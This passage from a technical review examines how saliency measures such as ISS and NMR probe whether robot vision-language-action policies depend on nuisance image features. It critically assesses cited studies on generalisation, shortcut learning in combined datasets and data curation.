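ISS did best in every case, but the comparison favours it in several ways. ISS consists of changes in the action, so it is likely to shift when the action does. The patch alteration also uses the same kind of random blurred mask as ISS. The attention weights came from the image encoder, which processes the picture before it is combined with the instruction, so they could not reflect which object the robot was supposed to pick up. Attention from the part of the network that generates actions would have been a stronger baseline. Most importantly, the test does not check whether the highlighted regions are the ones that matter most.

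They also added noise to the nuisance regions and measured how stable the heat maps were. On a scale where 1 means no change in the pattern, token norms scored 0.999, ISS 0.995 and attention 0.959. Since token norms did worst in the fidelity test and best here, stability is weak evidence that a map is right.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) independently tested ISS on four navigation models. At 200 decision points, people marked the image regions that mattered for choosing the next move. Of the 1% of pixels that ISS ranked highest, 48–66% lay in the marked regions, compared with 42–52% for integrated gradients. The difference disappeared for the top 50% of pixels. However, agreement with people is an ambiguous test, because if a policy relies on the wrong object, a faithful map should disagree with their markings.

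### Can blurring measure dependence on the right features?

A policy that has only seen sharp images may change its action because a blurred image is unfamiliar, not because the blur removed information. Comparing the response to an edit with the response to the same edit elsewhere helps to separate these two causes. When Sun and colleagues replaced whole images with a plain colour, all 23 combinations responded on average, but only six responded significantly more to an edit of the landmark than to the same edit elsewhere. Without the second edit, an experimenter might have mistaken a general sensitivity to altered images for dependence on the landmark. The other combinations may still have used the landmark, because its outline often remained visible.

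Another check is to replace the input in several ways. Kim and Park (2026) did this in *IMPACT-VLA*, using OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. They divided each run into phases and, within a phase, replaced one kind of input, such as the wrist camera image or the instruction. They replaced camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blur or random noise. The importance rankings from these replacements agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. They replaced whole images, though, and rankings of small regions might agree less.

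Blurring can also remove too little. A blurred red cup is still a red blob in the same place, so a policy that relies on the cup's position may barely react. ISS cannot distinguish the effect of the cup's position from that of its printed pattern, because both lie in the same region. Moving the cup and changing its pattern in separate edits would distinguish them.

Another difficulty with NMR is that someone must decide which regions are nuisances. Zhang and colleagues include shadows among the nuisance cues in one of their examples. But a gripper's shadow on the table can show how high the gripper is, which is hard to judge from a single camera. A policy that used this cue would have a higher NMR even though using it is sensible.

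A policy that relies on non-causal features could also have a low NMR. The table counts as relevant because it is a support for the task, so a policy could depend on the pattern of the tablecloth and still have a low NMR. The robot's arm also counts as relevant, so a policy that continues its last movement, as in the copycat problem, could infer that movement from the arm and have an NMR near zero.

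Even when the regions are clearly defined, researchers still have to locate them in every image. Zhang and colleagues replayed their episodes in a simulator, RLBench, which labels each pixel exactly. A real robot would need a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects, and its mistakes would carry over into the NMR. Sun and colleagues cross-checked the outputs of several vision models to get reliable masks of landmarks. After checking visibility, identity and image history, they kept only 7,228 of 118,706 candidate landmarks.

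Finally, a change in the policy's action does not always cause the task to fail. The policy can correct a 2 cm error while the gripper is in mid-air, but the same error at the moment of grasping may make the robot fail to pick up the cup. The size of the score also depends on how the policy expresses its actions. In these experiments, π0.5's actions are joint angles and a gripper command. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves a gripper 70 cm from the shoulder by about 7 cm, while turning the last wrist joint by the same angle mainly rotates the gripper. A score based on squared changes in joint angles counts both turns equally unless the experimenter rescales them.

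*EWAM* (2026) gives an example of such a recovery. Its policy predicts future images internally before it acts. *EWAM* replaced these predictions with ones from another run, which made the robot miss a bottle on its first grasp in two runs. Once the replacements stopped, the policy located the bottle again and succeeded on its second attempt. The intervention clearly changed the action, but not the final outcome. For similar reasons, *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026), which uses random masks to compare cameras, warns against treating its maps as evidence about success.

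Kim and Park compared two ways of ranking inputs by importance. After replacing an input, they measured the effect on final success by running the task to its end, and separately measured the immediate change in the action. They then removed the one to five highest-ranked inputs and summarised the loss of success for each ranking. The loss was 0.81 for the ranking based on complete runs, 0.67 for the one based on immediate changes, and 0.28 for a random ranking. Ranking by immediate changes therefore identified the inputs a task needed much better than a random ranking did, but less well than ranking by complete runs.

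## Does measured dependence predict success in new environments?

If policies fail in new environments because they depend on nuisance features, success should be lower where measured dependence on those features is higher. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with one VLA on 41 simulated tasks and found a correlation of −0.77 between NMR and success rate. This correlation is strong, but differences in task difficulty could also produce it. Studies that compare different models on the same tasks avoid this problem, but most measure something other than dependence.

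### One policy on 41 tasks

The tasks come from AGNOSTOS, a benchmark that Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization*. It has 18 training tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and 23 test tasks that do not appear in training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on all the demonstrations and ran it on all 41 tasks. For each of five random seeds, the robot attempted every task 25 times, with the objects in new positions.

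| Tasks | Number of tasks | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18 | 59.1% | 0% and 100% |
| New, with similar objects or movements | 13 | 28.7% | 0% and 58.4% |
| New, with no similar objects or movements | 10 | 17.0% | 0% and 98.4% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Pulling a USB stick out of a computer, one of the wholly new tasks, had a 98.4% success rate. Without that task, the average for its group would be 7.9%. But π0.5 never completed three of the tasks it had trained on: putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder and fitting shapes into a sorter.

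Each combination of task and seed gives one NMR and one success rate, so there are 205 points. A correlation of −0.77 means a straight line through these points accounts for about 59% of the variation in success. This correlation uses the NMR of the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. Zhang and colleagues tried five cutoffs between 1% and 20% and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate a result, but probably only a little here, because they found a negative correlation at every cutoff and describe it as slightly weaker at the smallest and largest ones.

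### How much independent evidence is there?

The five seeds are five test runs of the same trained network, and they produced very similar results. On each of the 18 seen tasks, success varied by at most four percentage points between seeds, or one attempt in 25. For example, π0.5 put the money in the safe in 28% of attempts with every seed. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would typically have varied by about nine points from one set of 25 to the next, so the seeds may have reused the same arrangements of objects. Across all 205 data points, more than 99% of the variation in success is between tasks.

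Treating the data as 41 results is therefore safer than treating them as 205. With 205 independent points, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about −0.82 to −0.71. With 41, it would be about −0.87 to −0.61. Even the wider interval is far from zero, so the relation is unlikely to be a coincidence. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark of changes that happen while a robot is working, has a similar problem because several of its test cases share the same run. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related cases. Resampling whole tasks could do the same here.

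It is also odd that π0.5's success rates on the new tasks almost exactly match those of X-ICM, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark. X-ICM works very differently from π0.5. It gives a language model the objects' coordinates as text, along with examples from the training tasks, and the model writes out the robot's movements. The table compares both with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on six of the new tasks.

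| New task | π0.5 | X-ICM (7 billion parameters) | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take USB stick out of computer | 98.4 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| Put phone on base | 58.4 | 57.3 | 1.3 |
| Turn lamp off | 58.4 | 58.7 | 18.7 |
| Close toilet seat | 48.8 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Close microwave | 44.8 | 45.3 | 24.0 |
| Close fridge | 23.2 | 22.7 | 85.3 |

*Success rates in per cent. The π0.5 figures average 125 attempts per task and the others 75.*

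The success rates of π0.5 and X-ICM differ by at most 1.1 points on each of the 23 new tasks. Even if the two systems were equally good at every task, chance would typically produce gaps of five or six points on tasks where they succeed about half the time. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the match, and the published tables do not explain it. There may be a simple reason, but until somebody finds it, the success rates on the new tasks and any correlations that use them are less reliable than the small error bars suggest.

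### Seen and new tasks in one correlation

Assuming the success rates are accurate, the correlation is still hard to interpret because it combines seen and new tasks. π0.5 does much better on the tasks it trained on. If its heat maps are also cleaner on those tasks, NMR and success will be correlated even if dependence on the background never caused a failure.

In the published success rates, whether a task is seen or new has a correlation of about 0.49 with success. If NMR reflected only that difference, its correlation with success could not be stronger than 0.49 in either direction. A correlation of −0.77 therefore means that NMR and success are also related among the seen tasks, the new tasks, or both.

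However, that group could be the 18 seen tasks. The overall correlation could reflect a strong relation among the seen tasks and none among the 23 new ones, which are the tasks that matter for generalisation. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for seen and new tasks when they test the fidelity of their heat maps, but they give only the combined correlation between NMR and success. They could calculate the correlation for the new tasks alone without further experiments.

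Every new environment in AGNOSTOS also involves a new task, but ignoring nuisance features should help most when only the appearance changes. A correlation across new tasks therefore cannot show how well NMR would predict failures on a familiar task in a repainted kitchen, where its predictions might be more accurate.

### Hard tasks, small objects and erratic responses

The ring-and-peg task and the USB task show how much success depends on the task itself. Putting a ring on a peg requires precision, so a policy could base its actions entirely on the ring, the peg and the gripper and still fail every time. Pulling out the USB stick seems easy for most policies. Of the 17 other policies that Zhou and colleagues tested, 11 succeeded at least 77% of the time. π0.5's score of 98.4% is therefore weak evidence that it uses the right features.

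The same tasks tend to be hard for all policies. None of the 17 policies put the toilet roll on its stand, and none got the umbrella into its stand more than 1.3% of the time. A later method, *Decompose and Recompose* (2026), still scored 96.0% on the USB task and 0% on the umbrella task. Across the 23 new tasks, the average success of the 17 other policies correlates at about 0.7 with the success of π0.5, or about 0.5 without the USB task. The results of unrelated policies are therefore a moderately good predictor of where π0.5 will fail, without any information about which parts of the image π0.5 uses.

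Task difficulty would produce a correlation between NMR and success only if something about the hard tasks also raised NMR. This could happen in at least three ways.

One is the size of the objects. NMR selects a fixed share of the pixels, so if the relevant regions are very small, it can include nuisance regions that the policy ignores. Small objects are also often harder to grasp. In most camera views, the arm and the table are probably large enough to keep NMR from including ignored regions in this way, but a milder version of the problem could arise when a blurry heat map spreads beyond a small object's edges.

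A second possibility is that π0.5 responds erratically to any change in an unfamiliar scene. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, masking changed the action about six times as much on new tasks as on seen ones (an average squared change of 0.0064 against 0.0010). A uniform rise in the scores would leave NMR unchanged. But if the responses also became more random, NMR would move towards its value for a random heat map, which is the share of the image made up of nuisance regions. A high NMR would then reflect erratic responses to an unfamiliar task rather than reliance on the wall.

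Finally, if Zhang and colleagues calculated NMR from images of the robot's own attempts, failure itself could have raised NMR, since a robot that has missed its target may see more of the background. They describe their protocol as strictly offline, which suggests that they used recorded demonstrations instead, but they also describe computing success and ISS together for each seed. If they used demonstrations, failure could not have affected the images, but all five seeds would share the same images, so the repeated points would add even less information.

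Zhang and colleagues list each task's success rate but not its NMR, so it is unclear whether the ring-and-peg and USB tasks follow the general trend. If the ring-and-peg policy had a low NMR, it would be an example of a policy that uses the right parts of the image but lacks the precision to succeed.

### Comparing policies on the same task

One improvement would be to compare NMR with the value expected from a random ranking. An NMR of 0.3 is half the chance value if nuisance regions fill 60% of the image, but above the chance value if they fill 20%. Subtracting the nuisance share of the image from NMR, or including that share and the target object's size in the statistical model, would remove part of the effect of the camera view.

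A better test would use several policies. Let y_ij be the success rate of policy *i* on task *j*, and n_ij its NMR on that task. One could then fit

y_ij = a_i + b_j + β·n_ij + error.

The term a_i describes how good policy i is in general, and b_j describes how easy task j is for all the policies. A negative β would mean that a policy does worse than expected on tasks where its NMR is unusually high. Separating the difficulty of a task from the effect of NMR requires more than one policy, because a single policy has only one NMR and one average success rate per task.

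A made-up example shows how misleading a comparison across tasks can be:

| Policy | Task | NMR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.1 | 90% |
| B | Easy | 0.3 | 95% |
| A | Hard | 0.5 | 10% |
| B | Hard | 0.7 | 15% |

Across these four results, the correlation between NMR and success is −0.86, stronger than in the real experiment. But on each task, the policy with the higher NMR succeeds more often, so a developer who picked the policy with the lower NMR would pick the worse one.

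*Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) found a similar gap with real data. It studies robots that look up a recorded experience and reuse it in a new scene. When all pairs of recorded and new scenes were pooled, the visual distance between the two scenes predicted success well. With changes in appearance, a randomly chosen successful pair had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen failed pair 85–96% of the time. But choosing among recordings by visual distance gave only weak results. A measure can therefore help identify situations where a robot is likely to fail without helping much to choose what the robot should do.

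Researchers could compare one policy's successful and failed attempts at the same task. Measuring NMR at the start of each attempt, before the robot has made a mistake, would keep the failure from affecting the measurement. The object's position would still vary, and some positions are harder than others, but this difference is much smaller than the one between a USB stick and an umbrella stand.

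### Comparing visual encoders

In an older study, *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared models instead of tasks. They froze 15 pre-trained image encoders and trained a small network on top of each to imitate demonstrations. For every encoder they trained 60 policies, covering ten simulated tasks, two camera angles and three random seeds. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine distractor objects. They tested every encoder on the same tasks and changes, so differences in task difficulty could not explain why some did better than others.

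They looked for a property of the encoder that predicts success under these changes. For vision transformers, the best predictor was how closely the attention in the last layer followed the outlines of objects. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the attention map covers 100 pixels, the object covers 80 and they share 60, the index is 60/120, or 0.5.

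Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was a poor predictor of these models' success in new environments. So was shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its shape and texture conflict. Success in the training environment was a better predictor, but with clear exceptions. With one encoder, success fell from about 40% to about 7% when the scene changed. Encoders designed for robot manipulation had no general advantage, and the best of them ranked seventh.

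Burns and colleagues lacked ImageNet accuracy and shape bias for five encoders, including three vision transformers, so they tested these two measures on fewer models than they used for the Jaccard index. This makes the comparison slightly uneven. The correlation with the Jaccard index could also come from pre-training. They note that some of the more robust encoders were pre-trained on heavily altered images, for example with changed colours. Such training could make an encoder robust and also make its attention follow objects, without the attention causing the robustness.

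They also ran a small test on a real two-armed robot, trained with 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver. They then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. The policy built on MoCo-v3, an encoder with object-focused attention, succeeded in four of ten attempts. The policy built on MVP, an encoder designed for control, succeeded in none. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. The failures are perhaps more informative than the success rates. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy located it reliably but often gripped it in the wrong place.

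The encoder's attention does not establish what the policy depends on, because the network on top of the encoder may ignore the object that the attention map highlights, or use background information that the encoder also passes on. The encoders were also fixed, so their attention did not adapt to the robot's task. The study therefore supports a more limited claim, that encoders which separate objects from their surroundings are a better basis for policies that have to cope with changes in appearance. One would expect this if dependence on the right objects mattered, but the study did not measure dependence.

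The relation also appears in familiar environments. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the pictures used to pre-train encoders and tested the resulting policies on simulated manipulation without deliberately changing the scenes' appearance. For two pre-training methods, it reports a correlation of 0.72 between how well the encoder's attention picked out objects and how often the robot succeeded. Encoders with object-focused attention may simply be better for robots in both familiar and new scenes.

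### What happens when the encoder adapts

Many policies, including VLAs, adjust their encoders during training on robot data. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) studied this in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and practise inside it. The researchers used two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, and either kept them fixed, adjusted their last layers or adjusted all their layers. One task was to pick up an object from a table, and the hardest test replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. The other task was simulated driving, and the hardest tests took place in fog and darkness.

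| Property | Correlation in driving | Correlation in the table task |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of attention with objects | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Performance in familiar conditions | −0.22 | −0.50 |

*Correlation of each property with performance under the largest change.*

The result for attention agrees with that of Burns and colleagues, but the result for ImageNet accuracy does not. Jones and colleagues suggest that both properties in their experiment reflect how much an encoder has forgotten. Training on the robot's task makes an encoder lose some of what it learned from millions of varied images, including its ability to pick out objects, recognise them and tolerate unusual lighting. These abilities would then decline together. The experiment also covers only six combinations of encoder and training method, and with six points, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95%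 confidence interval from about zero to 0.98.

Some individual results go against the correlation. Adjusting an encoder's last layers made it worse at picking out objects, yet in three of four comparisons the agent with the adjusted encoder did better under the largest change than the agent with the fixed one. Jones and colleagues think the adjusted encoders had lost some general ability but suited the task better. A small loss of attention to objects can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to a better policy.

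The agents whose encoders had changed most fit the causal account better. On the dark table, they did worse than an agent that acted at random, and they tended to turn the camera away from the table. The fully adjusted CLIP encoder's attention was spread across the table, and Jones and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to use the wood's texture. They did not change only the texture and measure how the agent's actions changed, so this remains a hypothesis. NMR might miss the problem because it counts the table as a relevant part of the scene.

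### Evidence from other policies

No one seems to have published a replication of the NMR result on a second policy. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with other VLAs and benchmarks to future work. Makowski and colleagues applied ISS to four navigation models, but they compared the heat maps with human judgements, not with the models' success.

The closest comparison across kinds of policy is partly a counterexample. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines three policies on a task in which two robot arms pick up an object, hand it over and put it down. BC-MLP uses only the current observation, while BC-RNN and Diffusion Policy also use earlier ones. BC-MLP's heat maps looked the most sensible to people. For example, its map for the left wrist camera highlighted the handle of a box. The other two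 policies' maps often highlighted parts of the scene that people would consider trivial.

With new backgrounds, however, BC-MLP did worst. The table gives the results after a training method that mixed unrelated pictures into the images:

| Policy | Familiar scene | New backgrounds | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 46% | 5% | 11% |
| BC-RNN | 57% | 20% | 35% |
| Diffusion Policy | 89% | 58% | 65% |

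Part of the difference comes from general skill, since Diffusion Policy was also much better in the familiar scene. But the policies with less sensible heat maps also kept a larger share of their success. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the parts of an image that are useful to a network may differ from those people consider important, especially when a policy can combine several cameras, the positions of the arms and its recent history. They compared a few selected images by eye and computed their maps from gradients in the encoder instead of changes in the action, so the result does not test NMR. It is still a reason not to trust a policy just because its heat map looks right.

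*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a score instead of visual judgement to measure how well four agents' heat maps matched the task-relevant pixels when the images were disturbed. The agent trained with the paper's own method had the highest F1 score, 0.566, where 1 is a perfect match, and the next best had 0.463. Scores like these could be compared with success across many policies, but four agents are too few to establish a correlation.

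Results from several VLAs already support a simpler measure. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) tested four VLAs, including π0.5, after changes to the arm, gripper, camera or lighting. It measured how far each change moved the encoder's internal representation of the wrist camera's image. This distance shows how unfamiliar the new image is to the encoder, not which parts of the image the policy uses. Even so, for all four policies, the distance ranked the new setups in order of how much success changed.

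The distance was less useful for predicting whether a particular setup would cause a significant drop in success. It beat always guessing the more common outcome for only one of the four policies (87% against 79% correct). It also missed failures caused by a gripper's physical behaviour rather than its appearance. NMR might miss those failures too, since a policy can look at the right object and still lose its grip. But the distance is easier to compute because it needs no labels for nuisance regions and no masked runs of the policy, so a test of NMR on several policies should check whether NMR predicts any failures that the distance does not.

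## Does breaking correlations in the training data help in new environments?

Comparisons between tasks or encoders don't establish whether policies fail because they depend on nuisance features. Training data are easier to control, so researchers can train one policy on data where a nuisance feature is correlated with the right action and another on data where it isn't, then test both in conditions that break the correlation. Breaking it in training usually raised success, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. But new data can also help for other reasons, and in one study the policies stopped relying on the nuisance feature but still didn't learn the task.

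### How combining datasets creates correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings used to train many VLAs. Different laboratories made the recordings with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one. The look of a scene therefore reveals which laboratory recorded it, and so which tasks are likely. When Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three went to pick up a coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

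Correlations can also arise within one laboratory. In a sub-dataset from Berkeley, people moving around occasionally changed the background, and the tasks happened to change at the same times.

Xing and colleagues use a simple model to show how the correlation depends on the data. Let *u* be the causal features, such as the object's position and the instruction, and *v* the nuisance features, such as the camera's viewpoint. Two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data. Within each sub-dataset *u* and *v* are independent, but the two sub-datasets have no values of *u* or *v* in common. The measure of correlation is normalised mutual information,

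2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

*H* is entropy, which measures variety in bits. Two equally likely values have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. *I* is the number of bits of information that one feature gives about the other. The ratio is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

In the combined data, the viewpoint reveals which of the two laboratories made the recording, so *I* is 1 bit. The entropy of *u* is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus 1 bit for the choice of laboratory, and the same goes for *v*. If *C* is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the ratio is

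4 / (C + 4).

| Positions and viewpoints in each sub-dataset | C | Normalised mutual information | Positions still possible once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 of each | 12 | 0.25 | 8 of 16 |

Xing and colleagues' conclusion that more variety within each sub-dataset weakens the correlation is only partly true, because *I* falls as a share of the total but stays at 1 bit. It stays there because the viewpoint rules out half of the positions in every row. With one position per laboratory, the viewpoint alone is enough to choose the action. With eight, the policy also has to look for the object, but it can still use the viewpoint to decide which half of the positions to consider, and this fails when someone swaps the cameras.

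Sharing values between the sub-datasets is a more direct way to reduce the correlation. Let *K* be the total probability that the two sub-datasets give to shared values of *u* and *v*, which is at most 4. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit of (4 − *K*)/(*C* + 4 − *K*) on the normalised mutual information, which reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their values. However, their proof requires each shared value to be equally common in both. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two object positions. The first laboratory uses the left camera 90% of the time and, independently, puts the object on the left 90% of the time, while the second does each only 10% of the time. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the normalised mutual information of the combined data is about 0.32.

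An analysis of a linear policy by Xing and colleagues suggests that when two features are perfectly correlated, like the positions of the cup and the bowl, training gives more weight to the one that differs more between the sub-datasets. Suppose viewpoint and position are numbers centred on zero, and viewpoint varies three times as much. If both weights start at zero, the viewpoint's weight grows three times as fast. The policy then multiplies that weight by a number three times as large, so viewpoint supplies nine tenths of the prediction. In Open X-Embodiment, the scenes differ a lot between laboratories while the instructions are fairly similar, which may be why the policies neglected the instruction.

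### Swapping the viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, with a robot that had to put a bowl on a red plate. The ten tasks differed in the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction, and the camera angle was the nuisance feature. In training, one set of positions always appeared with one range of camera angles, and another set with another range. The tests swapped the two ranges. Every position and roughly every angle had appeared in training, so a policy that ignored the angle should have had little trouble.

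Xing and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, which already had extensive training on robot data. With little variety and widely separated angles, all three failed every swapped test. A wider range of angles within each set, or a smaller gap between the two ranges, made the policies rely less on the shortcut and led to some successes. More bowl positions per set also helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. As the data improved, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to succeed. The researchers chose the angles to include the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiments show the direction of the effects but not how varied a real dataset has to be.

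More variety can also make generalisation worse. In another test, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success on new combinations to zero. When ten equally common tasks share two viewpoints, the viewpoint gives 1 bit of information about the task, whereas a separate viewpoint for each task gives all 3.3 bits needed to identify it. As *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes, more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

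The same problem occurred on a real robot arm. π0 learned from 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by a left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by a right camera. Both bags were always on the table. In the tests, Xing and colleagues asked the robot to move each bag while giving it the other camera's view. People watched the videos and gave each attempt a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

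| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two bags, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

With ten attempts for each swapped pair, the gap between 20% and 75% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 55% and 75% could be. The result for the third object is particularly informative because the new demonstrations never showed either bag from the other camera, and only made the viewpoint a less reliable guide to the object. If the third object had as many demonstrations from each camera as the original bag, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and object fell from 1 to 0.4. The generated images, by contrast, came close to showing the policy the test conditions.

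Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues did not compare this with adding the same number of demonstrations of the original pairs. But the larger number of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because π0 could have fit more demonstrations of the same pairs by following either the camera or the instruction.

### A correlated goal

An older video game experiment shows that a few exceptions to a correlation in the training data can be enough to help. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of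 the level. The feature correlated with the coin was therefore a possible goal, reaching the end of the level, rather than a background. CoinRun generates endless different levels, but this variety did not help because the coin was at the end of every training level.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent also found coins placed earlier in the level.

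Not every small change worked so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and made this region larger from one experiment to the next. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner is still a good way to find cheese that is always near it. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward for that level.

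The 2% figure does not apply directly to robots. A game can generate as many training levels as needed, so 2% of them is still plenty of examples. In the two-bag experiment, 2% of the training data would have been less than one demonstration.

### Losing the shortcut without learning the task

Breaking a correlation removes the benefit of using it, but the policy still has to learn something better. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, using a simulated table with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on it. The instruction named one object for the robot to grasp. At first, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 cm region, so the robot could work out roughly where to reach from the name alone. They then enlarged the regions in two steps, and finally placed the objects anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm surface. At each stage,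 they trained new policies and tested them with the same kind of placement.

| Policy | Placement | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
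| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm regions | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

*Results from 100 attempts each. "Any object" counts a grasp at any time during the attempt.*

With fully random placement, a policy cannot infer an object's location from its name, but both policies almost always failed. These tests used the same conditions as training, so a change of environment did not cause the failures.

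SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, seems to have combined the shortcut with what it saw. With the 12 by 16 cm regions, always moving to the centre of the named object's region would have brought it within 5 cm of the object only about half the time. It came that close every time, so it must have used the cameras to find the object within the region. The model of two laboratories would lead us to expect this when there are many positions, with the policy using the correlated feature to narrow the search and vision to find the exact position.

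Another experiment tested new pairs of objects and regions. Each object appeared in three of the five small regions during training and in the other two in the new pairs. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of attempts with familiar pairs and in none with new pairs. The share of attempts that ended near the right object fell from 100% to 2%, though the robot still grasped some object in 31% of attempts with new pairs.

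These results look much worse than those for the third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment, although the training data had weakened the correlation in both. The small number of training arrangements may be part of the reason. If each training scene had one object per region, and each region could hold three of the objects, only 12 or 13 arrangements were possible. SmolVLA could have learned to recognise each one as a whole, which would not help with a new arrangement. The two studies also used different policies and tasks.

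Emukpere and colleagues found that, with objects placed anywhere, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA's success rate at 1–2% and raised that of π0.5 only from 4% to 6%. They argue that lack of data was therefore not the problem. But their standard training run uses 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.8 million examples, while 100,000 demonstrations contain about five million recorded moments. Unless they trained for longer than this, the policies did not see all of the larger dataset even once, and the experiment shows only that more data did not help with a fixed amount of training.

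They also argue that the policies could grasp objects but failed to select the right one. Their evidence is that SmolVLA succeeded in 15% of attempts when trained and tested with only one object on the table, compared with 2% with two objects. But if selection were the only difficulty, the robot should have grasped one of the two objects about as often as it had grasped the single object. The share of attempts with any grasp instead fell from 24% to 4%. SmolVLA had apparently not learned to locate objects reliably once they could be anywhere. The new pairs are better evidence for a selection problem, because the robot often picked up the wrong object in those tests.

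### Removing demonstrations

Adding data may help just by showing the policy more situations. One way to exclude this explanation is to remove data instead. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot that had to take a book from a shelf. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (March 2026), includes the same experiment. The robot should pull the book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The training data contained both movements equally often, but the horizontal pull appeared more often with a white background.

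All the tests used the white background, with small changes to the number and positions of the other books. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell.

To find the demonstrations responsible, Agia and colleagues ran the policy 25 times and recorded each success or failure. For every action in these runs, they estimated how much each demonstration had made the policy more likely to take it. For each demonstration, they then added the estimates from successful runs and subtracted those from failed ones. A demonstration with a low total had mostly encouraged actions that led to failure. Many of the lowest-ranked demonstrations showed horizontal pulls in front of the white background. When the researchers trained a new policy without low-ranked demonstrations, success rose to 84%.

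Other ways of selecting data helped little. Two methods that scored demonstrations for quality ranked the horizontal pulls higher, because these varied less from one demonstration to the next. Another method compared the scenes in successful and failed runs and identified the stacked book as the problem. The book was correlated with failure, but the white background caused the policy to choose the wrong movement.

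The new policy learned from fewer demonstrations and no new scenes, so wider coverage cannot explain the improvement. But the experiment doesn't show whether the policy stopped using the background. Agia and colleagues chose the demonstrations by running the policy in front of the white background and tested it there too, so a policy that had become more likely to pull vertically whenever it saw white could also have done better. Testing it with the other background, with and without a stacked book, would distinguish these explanations.

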